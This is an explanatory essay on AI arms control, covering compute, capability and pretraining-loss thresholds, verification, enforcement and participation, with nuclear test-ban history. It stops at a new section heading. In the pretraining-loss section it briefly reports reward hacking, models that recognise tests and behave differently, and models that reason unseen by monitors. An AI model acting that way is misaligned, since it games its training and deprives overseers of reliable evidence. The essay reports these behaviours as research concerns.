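# Thresholds, verification, enforcement and participation in AI arms control

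## The four elements of an arms-control agreement

In arms control, states, including hostile ones, agree to limit part of their military power. Governments have used it on warships, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological arms. Since 2023 researchers have drafted similar agreements for the most capable artificial intelligence, and the idea has now reached the heads of AI companies. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people.

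An arms-control agreement needs a threshold that defines what the parties may not do, verification so that each can check whether the others comply, enforcement in case one does not, and participation by every party whose absence would defeat the agreement's purpose. It is less clear how useful any of these is when another is missing. A treaty with a good threshold but no verification might do some good, do none, or make people feel safer than they are.

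### Cooperation between potential enemies

The most widely used definition of arms control comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's book *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). For them, its essential feature is a common interest and the possibility of "cooperation even between potential enemies with respect to their military establishments". Robert Jervis quotes this passage in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* and explains why the idea was new. In the 1950s, most people who worked on disarmament expected it either to follow better relations between the superpowers or to bring them about, and they treated it as separate from military planning. Schelling and Halperin argued that the two sides had strong reasons to cooperate on military policy, where their hostility seemed greatest, because a nuclear war could leave both worse off than not fighting.

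*Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (Larsen and Wirtz, 2009) lists Schelling and Halperin's aims for arms control: to make war less likely, to lower the cost of preparing for it, and to limit its scope and violence if it occurs. Reducing the number of weapons is the goal of disarmament but is not one of these aims. An arms-control agreement can even allow some forces to grow if that makes a crisis less dangerous.

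Arms control does not require the parties to trust each other. Robert Bowie, who directed Harvard's Center for International Affairs, assumed in his essay for the 1960 *Daedalus* special issue *Arms Control* that the Soviet Union would keep or break agreements as its interests suggested. A limit would therefore hold only where compliance served those interests better than evasion. The parties had to agree on the limits, how to check them and the consequences of a violation, and Bowie stressed that these affect one another. He did not list participation, presumably because he was thinking mainly of two superpowers. The same issue included separate essays on the smaller powers and on Communist China.

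With participation added, the four elements are these:

- A threshold is a stated line, such as an amount of computation or a level of ability, above which an activity needs permission or may not happen at all.
- Verification is the collection and judgement of evidence on whether the parties keep their commitments. It includes inspections, the parties' own reports, and whatever a state can observe from outside with its satellites and seismometers, which diplomats call national technical means.
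- Enforcement consists of the responses that make a detected violation cost more than it gains. A protest that leaves the violator ahead does not qualify.
- Participation is the set of states and firms that the agreement binds. It is sufficient if those outside could not defeat the agreement's purpose, however many of them there are.

The rules, checks, institutions and responses together make up a regime.

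### Chips, training and frontier models

Most proposals for AI arms control count computation, whereas a missile treaty can count missiles. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts these weights little by little as it processes enormous amounts of text and other data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Frontier models are the most capable ones of their day.

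Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, explain why proposals so often start with training compute. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and greater capability can bring greater risk. Training compute is therefore a measurable proxy for what an agreement is meant to limit. They treat it as an "initial filter" for finding models worth a closer look, and they accept that it is imperfect.

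Computation on this scale is also hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale development as work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, and puts the frontier of early 2025 close to hundreds of thousands of chips. Those chips sit in large data centres that draw a lot of power and need heavy cooling. Electricity would be harder to account for because it has many other uses, and algorithms and data would be harder still because they take up almost no space. Specialised chips have fewer uses than electricity and are bulky in large numbers.

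Their production also depends on very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require. Tracking new chips therefore looks feasible, but finding existing ones is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so a government with spies and satellites should do better.

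Anyone who obtains a trained model's file can copy it at almost no cost, whereas a second missile is expensive. A cap on training therefore limits the making of new models but does little about copies of old ones. Bowie noted that a state could hide nuclear material in a small space but would still need delivery vehicles to use it, which are easier to find. A stolen model is partly similar, since it needs chips to run. It is uncertain how many chips it would need to do serious harm, and Baker and colleagues concede that dangerous use might not require large scale.

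AI also has wide civilian use, so a data centre is not suspicious in itself. To find out what happens inside, inspectors must get close to the weights and algorithms that are a company's most valuable secrets. Showing the weights to a rival would hand over the product itself, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union could tell each other where their nuclear bases were without handing over the weapons.

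The computation needed for a given ability also keeps falling as chips improve and algorithms become more efficient. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could maintain a fixed computation threshold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor frontier AI while defences catch up.

### A cap on training between two states

Suppose that two rival states, A and B, agree that nobody on their territory will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That number is the threshold. If a good chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a cluster of 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁹ and reaches the threshold in about 29 days. A cluster of 10,000 chips takes about 290 days. Anyone who breaks the agreement therefore needs either many chips or a long time, and the other state can look for either.

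Each state first declares its large data centres and reports what the chips in them did. Verification consists largely of testing these reports, and Baker and colleagues divide it into four questions: whether the declared jobs ran as described, whether those jobs obeyed the rule, whether the declared data centres also did unreported work, and whether any data centres are missing from the list. A sensible cheat would exploit whichever question the inspectors answer worst, so the system is roughly as good as its weakest check. For a cap on training, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reduces verification to two tasks: locating the computers, then establishing that the known ones are not carrying out a large training run.

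Now B's inspectors visit a site in A with 100,000 chips. From power-meter readings, they estimate that the chips performed about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations over the past 90 days. The jobs A declared add up to only 1.9 × 10²⁶. The difference of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is enough for one forbidden run, though a faulty meter or a carelessly kept log could also explain it.

Findings will often look like this, and B can respond to them without either staying silent or immediately declaring a breach. Baker and colleagues describe a series of escalating steps: asking for clarification, investigating, demanding more intrusive checks at that site, demanding that the chips stop for a while, and imposing a partial penalty. If A refuses to open its logs, B may treat the refusal itself as a sign of guilt, as states already can in nuclear non-proliferation.

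If B concludes that A cheated, it can drop its own cap, stop selling A chips, impose sanctions or, at the extreme, sabotage or attack the data centre. Bowie judged any such arrangement by whether the honest party could still protect itself despite whatever lead the violator was likely to gain before detection. Timing matters because if A's run took 29 days and B needs six months to agree on sanctions, A will have its model long before they take effect.

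Another state, C, did not sign the agreement and owns 100,000 chips. It can train the forbidden model itself or rent the chips to a company from A.

### Three conditionals, each with two readings

The example suggests that a threshold needs verification, verification needs enforcement, and enforcement needs participation. "Needs" could mean that each element is worthless without the next, or only that it is worth less. For thresholds, a single limit that was useful without verification would refute the stronger claim but not the weaker one. Refuting the weaker claim would require showing that verification would have added nothing.

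A threshold can depend on verification because a party that cannot see whether its rival complies, and would fall behind if the rival cheated, has a reason to cheat too. Baker and colleagues add that one-sided restraint on AI could weaken the careful state while leaving it exposed to the same dangers from everyone else's systems. This argument is strong only where the parties badly want what they have given up. Larsen and Wirtz report that the United States backed the bans on chemical and biological weapons because it judged that keeping such weapons would not improve its security even if other states kept theirs. A state in that position will comply whether or not anyone checks. Larsen and Wirtz also say that a formal treaty, inspections and an enforcement mechanism are "not always necessary", and they count the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992, in which Washington and Moscow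 acted without a formal treaty, as arms control. The claim that thresholds always depend on verification is therefore doubtful, but it may be close to right for AI, because states and firms badly want more capable models.

Verification and enforcement are separate tasks, often done by different bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities, but it mainly leaves enforcement to states by reporting apparent violations to the UN Security Council. A finding has some value even if nobody punishes the violator, because the other parties can stop relying on the rule and prepare. Bowie thought exposure might also unite other states against the offender. Both points count against the strong claim that a finding gives nobody a reason to comply if no action follows.

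How much of this counts as enforcement depends partly on the definition. If B's return to the race hurts A more than the secret run helped it, then B has enforced the agreement without any court or sanctions committee. Enforcement in this broad sense does seem close to indispensable, but that claim is much harder to defend if the word covers only penalties from an international body. Bowie saw no prospect of a body that could coerce the superpowers, and expected the parties to depend on self-help.

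He also noticed that the available remedies limit how strict a rule the parties can safely accept. A small evasion changes little while both sides keep large arsenals, but it could be decisive when they have almost no weapons. A strict cap on AI would probably have the same problem, because the further everyone else holds back, the more one party could gain from a secret training run.

Enforcement depends on participation because a state outside the agreement can either carry out the prohibited activity itself or help a member escape the penalty. In the strong version of this argument, one capable state outside is enough to make penalties among the members pointless. One absent state with advanced chips matters more than a hundred without them, which is why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the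 United States and China, with chip tracking and limits measured in FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues also regard those two countries as indispensable.

The weak reading allows for a coalition that only slows outsiders, for example by refusing to sell them chips. That advantage may shrink over time, because more actors become capable of a violation as the computation it requires falls. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other controls do. Participation also affects whether there is an agreement to enforce, since A and B may never accept a cap if they expect C to overtake them.

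A partial measure could also be worse than no agreement. Donald Brennan, whose definition appears in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), held that arms control should remove more danger than its measures introduce. One such danger is false assurance, which is more confidence in safety than an agreement's checks and responses can support. Bowie wanted any party to be free to withdraw at short notice, partly to prevent "false reliance" on an agreement for protection it could not give. If A's declarations are false and B believes them, B may watch A less closely, put off its own precautions, and end up worse off when it learns the truth than if the two had never agreed on a cap.

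## What a threshold for AI can measure

States A and B agreed to count operations, but they are worried about what the finished models can do. A threshold for AI therefore has to separate the more dangerous models from the less dangerous ones, and outsiders have to be able to observe whether anyone has crossed it. Negotiators of missile treaties rarely had to choose between these requirements, because missiles are themselves the danger and satellites can photograph them. With AI, outsiders can most easily see chips and electricity, which are several steps removed from any harm. Testing whether a model can break into a bank's network is much closer to the harm, but it requires access to the model.

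The main candidates are training compute, capability evaluations (tests of what a trained model can do) and pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training.

### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest of these to observe, because large runs are hard to hide, but it has become much more doubtful how well it tracks danger. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports McCandlish's view that a cutoff at 10²⁶ can miss capable models, and that reliance on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside regulation. Since June 2026 Anthropic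 has recommended 10²⁵ instead.

The higher figure matters because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use it to define frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further than McCandlish. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 机器之心, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer that put no limit on its own research might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and later training all use it. That is a reason to count everything a company's chips do, not only its largest run, though much of the total would come from serving customers.

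The disclosure caused some alarm among people who had planned agreements around chips. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN called it bad news for most frameworks that rely on verifying compute. One such framework, Plan A, would publish advances in training methods on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest, and that what matters is how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that training improvements from later in 2026 would cut this to about 10²⁶.

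It is easy to calculate how quickly a fixed cap weakens if the rate of software improvement is known, but that rate is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates it by comparing the growth in models' ability with the growth in their training compute and attributing to better software whatever the extra compute does not explain. This requires figures that companies usually keep secret. Nesov's threefold improvement is a guess, used here only to show how the arithmetic works.

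Suppose a treaty holds its cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, and better methods divide the compute needed for any given ability by a factor *r* each year. After *t* years, a run at the cap produces an ability that would have taken 10²⁴ × *r*ᵗ FLOP with first-year methods, a quantity often called effective compute. To hold ability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to 10²⁴ ÷ *r*ᵗ FLOP. A thousand of the chips in the earlier example, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, and the number of chips needed to reach the same ability in that time falls every year.

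| Years after the cap | Effective compute at the cap, *r* = 3 | Chips for the original ability, *r* = 3 | Effective compute at the cap, *r* = 9 | Chips for the original ability, *r* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 333 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 111 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 111 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 12 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 37 | 7.3 × 10²⁶ | 1 or 2 |

The columns for *r* = 9 show progress twice as fast as at *r* = 3, since two years of threefold gains then arrive in one. Such a doubling is plausible. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. The estimate is for ability rather than training efficiency, so it does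 not establish that *r* has risen from 3 to 9.

A model with 27 times as much effective compute is not 27 times as capable, because each further gain in ability usually requires multiplying compute, not adding a fixed amount. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, would fit under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP after about 4.2 years if *r* is 3, and after about 2.1 years if *r* is 9.

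These figures may overstate how fast a low cap becomes outdated. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new training methods help little in small runs but much more in large ones. A rate estimated from frontier models would then be too high for runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty that also restricted research would slow progress further. Even so, the table shows that, whatever the value of *r*, a fixed cap tracks the danger less and less well, while a cap lowered to keep up soon forbids runs on hardware that fits in a single room.

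### Reinforcement learning and computation at run time

The difficulty comes from new kinds of training as well as from better methods for the same kind. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward. Models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems in this stage. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as they had before. The change came in April 2024 and roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning.

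A training cap can include reinforcement learning if the treaty defines training broadly enough, and Anthropic's figure includes it. But a training cap doesn't cover the computation used to run a finished model. On a well-known mathematics competition, giving models a hundred times as much computation per answer has typically raised their scores from roughly 20% to roughly 80%. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning appears to produce about half the gain of a tenfold increase in computation per answer, so the same improvement through training would take about ten thousand times as much reinforcement learning. A state that kept to the cap could therefore recover some of the lost ability with chips it was openly using to serve customers. It would have to use the extra computation for every answer, which limits how many copies of the model it could run like this.

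*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) anticipated part of this. It defines the "pretraining frontier" as the most that larger pretraining runs can achieve on their own, and predicts that regulation will become more diffuse and complex as developers look for gains elsewhere. It recommends more transparency and a search for new technical bottlenecks that regulators could use as they now use chips.

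### Capability evaluations

The obvious alternative is to test finished models and ban, or set conditions on, those that can do certain things. A good test of whether a model can do AI research unaided would stay relevant however little compute was used to train the model. It would also cover the effects of reinforcement learning and of extra computation at run time, provided the testers allowed enough of that computation.

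However, a fixed test becomes less useful for telling models apart as they approach its highest achievable score. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. If a treaty had set its limit at 95% on MMLU, no honestly tested model could have exceeded it, however capable the model was.

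METR tried to avoid this with a measure that has no natural ceiling. It gives models tasks that people have also completed, and rates each task by how long the people took. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in the original results, the length of the tasks frontier models could finish doubled every four months, a rate that would take them from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in a year. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so few were long enough to challenge the best models.

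In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. Both kinds create problems for a threshold. Timing several experts on a month-long task takes months of skilled work, so it is tempting to estimate the time instead, but a state that disliked the result could dispute the estimate. Open-ended work often has no answer that a computer can check. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

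A high score on coding tasks may overstate a model's ability to run a research programme, which requires deciding which questions are worth asking. Many proposed limits aim to prevent models from having this ability, but the tests are weakest at measuring it.

Outsiders also need to know which model to test. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's own version of Epoch's index, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. An inspector who bought access as a customer would have missed the difference. Testing can also come too late, because it can show that a model should not have been built only after the model exists. A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, which makes the result less informative.

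### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that falls somewhere between compute and evaluations. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, called a token. Its loss on a passage of *N* tokens is

L = −(1/N) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token N)],

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale: with natural logarithms it equals *e* to the power *L*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time.

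Pachocki's essay of 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, called for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models' behaviour and could monitor it well enough. They would also agree on common tests and ways to check each other's safety claims. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. Altman and Brockman adopted perplexity as a measure in their own proposal eight days later.

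Loss is an attractive measure because it summarises a broad range of abilities in one number and does not reach a ceiling as quickly as an exam score. A sharp drop can be a sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test, and developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins. Unlike a count of operations, it also reflects improvements in training methods. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) gives an example from figures OpenAI published for 13 models on text from its own codebase. The logarithm of the models' perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

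Pachocki acknowledged four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Scores are hard to compare between companies, they do not correspond to particular dangers, they leave out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a published loss of 0.761 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has one of 0.237, but this does not mean Anthropic is three times further ahead. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score depends on the data and on how a company divides text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make scores comparable fairly easily by using a shared set of test passages.

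Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit. The most basic is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures for several models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

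| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. According to Mowshowitz, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the company's progress in that time came after pretraining.

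The same data support Pachocki better for 2026. Between Fable 5 and the strongest internal model of November, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 while its ability score rose from 169.9 to 186.3, and the models in between rank in nearly the same order on both measures. Loss seems to rank successive generations fairly well but to fail when models differ mainly in their later training. It is less clear how much ability a given drop in loss brings. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, but METR found no matching acceleration in its ability scores.

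Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to make loss a less reliable measure, an example of Goodhart's law. A developer could change how training winds down, add a second training objective, or format its data differently from the test passages. Each change could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product, and the developer would lose almost nothing because customers do not pay for low loss. Larsen and colleagues give the cruder example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual training objective was evasion or honest research.

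Kaplan thinks a broad ability score is harder to distort, because a company would have to damage its product or lie to do so. This argument holds for a company with customers, but it is much weaker for a military laboratory with a secret model and no customers to disappoint. Such laboratories are among the hardest cases for an agreement between states.

The remaining objection is that a limit on loss could make AI more dangerous by encouraging companies to apply more intense reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. A badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue the score at the expense of the task, and Anthropic uses thousands of training environments where this could happen. As evidence that stronger pretraining is safer, Kaplan reports misbehaviour scores for four models that went through later training together: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5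 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. There are only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise a test, which could have improved its score.

OpenAI's worry is nearly the opposite. As loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which deprives human monitors of one of their best sources of information. Kaplan accepts that this happens but hopes that better pretrained models will also be better monitors. The published evidence does not show which danger is greater, and a limit on either stage alone would let a company push harder on the other.

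Loss is also harder to observe than the chips used in training. To measure it, an inspector would need the pretrained model, test passages the developer had not seen, and some assurance that the final product came from that model, none of which a satellite can supply.

### Living with an imperfect measure

The measures can still be useful, because a threshold does not have to separate safe models from dangerous ones by itself. It can be used to choose which models get a closer look, as Scholefield and colleagues intended with their initial filter. A filter can catch many harmless models as long as examining them takes little effort, so it can be set well below the level that causes concern. Anthropic's move from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP makes sense if the threshold is a filter, and McCandlish expects the move to bring more Claude models under regulation. A ban has to catch fewer harmless models,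 because each one it catches is a loss to someone whose consent the agreement needs.

Combining measures that fail in different places can also help, because one may catch a model that another misses. Suppose a rule required scrutiny of any OpenAI model with a loss below 0.89 or an ability score above 145. It would catch GPT-4.5 through its loss and o3 through its score. Kaplan's counterproposal similarly keeps loss as an early warning and adds ability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how AI agents are overseen and how compute is divided between uses. Most of these numbers exist only inside the company, so Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk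 staff.

Larsen and colleagues defend a limit on loss, though they think it is incomplete and open to gaming. They expect observers to notice the worst evasions and the parties to amend the standard. Because the limit doesn't cover later training, they would add further limits. They are more concerned about what they call an overhang. If companies keep discovering better methods while the limit stops them from training stronger models, unused knowledge accumulates, and a thief or a company that breaks the rule could catch up very quickly. They still support the limit because the benefit of the delay may outweigh the harm from faster progress later, but they would prefer to restrict research on training methods as well.

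A few companies can amend a threshold more easily than rival governments can. Changing a treaty's threshold requires agreement from states that have already arranged their industries around the old one, and some of them will gain from delay. The parties could avoid repeated bargaining by writing a schedule into the treaty, such as lowering the compute cap by two thirds each year. But on that schedule, a cap of a thousand chips would fall below forty within three years, and inspectors would have to look inside computers they could once have counted from outside.

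## Limits that could not be checked: nuclear tests and biological weapons

Governments have agreed before to limits that they could not properly check, on underground nuclear tests and on biological weapons, with very different results.

The argument that such limits are meaningless has three premises:

1. Each party would gain something it wants by secretly exceeding the limit.
2. Neither party can see well enough whether the other exceeds it.
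3. Each party will hold back only if the other does.

If all three premises are true, neither party can make its restraint depend on its rival's, so both exceed the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, describes states as reasoning similarly, with each usually assuming as a precaution that the others would cheat if confident of not being caught. But the argument fails if any premise is false, and each can be true to a greater or lesser degree.

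### Three inspections or seven

A nuclear explosion in the open air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect. An underground explosion is detected mainly by the tremor it causes, and in the 1950s seismologists could not always tell that tremor from an earthquake. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out what a monitoring network could detect. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the scientists concluded that 170 control posts would detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The scientists left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified a visit to the site.

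The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban. The moratorium held for nearly three years without an agreed verification system. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists doubts about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing among the problems in the talks. The moratorium ended in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, when Nikita Khrushchev resumed testing openly rather than cheating in secret. John F. Kennedy followed within weeks.

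As the negotiations continued, they focused increasingly on how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the site of an unexplained tremor. Arthur Dean, who led the American delegation, explained the American figure in a letter preserved as *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963). The United States wanted to inspect one unidentified event in five. Soviet scientists estimated that no more than 60 such events occurred on their territory each year, which implied 12 inspections, while American scientists thought there were more and wanted up to 20. Better instruments allowed Dean to lower the request to between eight and ten. His Soviet counterpart, Vasily Kuznetsov, would accept two or three, and later said that Dean had agreed to three, which Dean denied. Time's *World test ban chronology* dates the American reduction to seven to February 1963, and according to Burr and Montford,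 Kennedy was willing to consider five or six.

None of these numbers of inspections would have guaranteed catching a secret test. Suppose that 60 unidentified tremors include ten secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and recognise every test they visit. Three inspections would miss all ten with a probability of (50/60) × (49/59) × (48/58), or about 57%, leaving a 43% chance of catching at least one. Seven inspections would raise that chance to 74%. If there were only one secret test, three inspections would have a 5% chance of catching it and seven would have a 12% chance. Real inspectors would do better because they would visit the most suspicious sites first.

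In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recommends that people designing limits on AI study the episode, and argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two governments also saw different risks in a visit. Dwight D. Eisenhower had hoped that inspection would open up Soviet society, and Khrushchev feared something close to that. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

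On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that day's meeting, the American and British envoys replied that they would prefer a complete ban but would accept a ban limited to three environments, without inspection. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed on 5 August, forbade tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal and became routine, and both superpowers used them to develop new weapons.

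The negotiators had set the limit roughly where each side could detect violations with its own instruments. This supports the claim that a threshold needs verification. Governments often refuse to sign a limit they cannot check, so the record contains fewer failures of unverified treaties than it otherwise would.

Verification was not the only obstacle in 1963. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an energetic programme of tests in every environment, so they would have had reason to oppose a complete ban even if seismometers had been perfect. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, accepted that a test ban carried some risk but thought the United States would be in more danger without one.

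### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974. It capped the yield (the energy released) of an underground weapons test at 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The two governments began observing the limit in 1976, but the US Senate did not consent to ratification until September 1990.

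A participant in the talks recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the delegates left the yield limit to their leaders and expected it to be between 100 and 300 kilotons. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) describe how the American figure rose. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Overnight, word came from Washington that the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, would accept nothing below 150. Stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits, and van der Vink and Paine think 150 was chosen mainly because it interfered least with American weapons.

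The treaty also gave both sides almost two years to test larger designs before the limit applied. The United States used the time to test designs at roughly two to seven times the limit, and assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same. Neither side therefore had much to gain from cheating at first. Officials under Nixon and Gerald Ford reasoned that seismologists would notice a sustained programme of oversized tests, and that a single violation would bring little military benefit.

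Detecting a 150-kiloton explosion was easy, but measuring its yield was much harder. Seismologists measure the size of the P waves, the first waves to arrive from an explosion, at many stations. They correct for distance and average the results into a magnitude, *m*, on a logarithmic scale. They then convert magnitude into yield using a curve fitted to explosions of known yield. The original American curve came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

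The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of passing P waves. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and transmits them strongly. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a curve for each site, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

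Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

Semipalatinsk: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 log 150, or 6.08. An analyst who uses the Nevada curve solves 6.08 = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* and reports a yield of about 470 kilotons. A slightly different pair of curves in the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives about 420 kilotons. With either pair, the test appears to have about three times its actual yield.

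The remedy is to subtract a correction from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada curve. Yield rises steeply with magnitude, so a small change in the correction can decide whether a test looks legal. With the curves from Khalturin and colleagues, the same 150-kiloton test gives these results:

| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield, kilotons |
|---|---|
| 0 | 467 |
| 0.20 | 264 |
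| 0.35 | 173 |
| 0.40 | 150 |
| 0.45 | 130 |

Too large a correction is also dangerous, because it can hide real violations. On these curves, a correction of 0.45 would make a 175-kiloton Soviet test look like a 150-kiloton one.

### Accusations and the joint experiments

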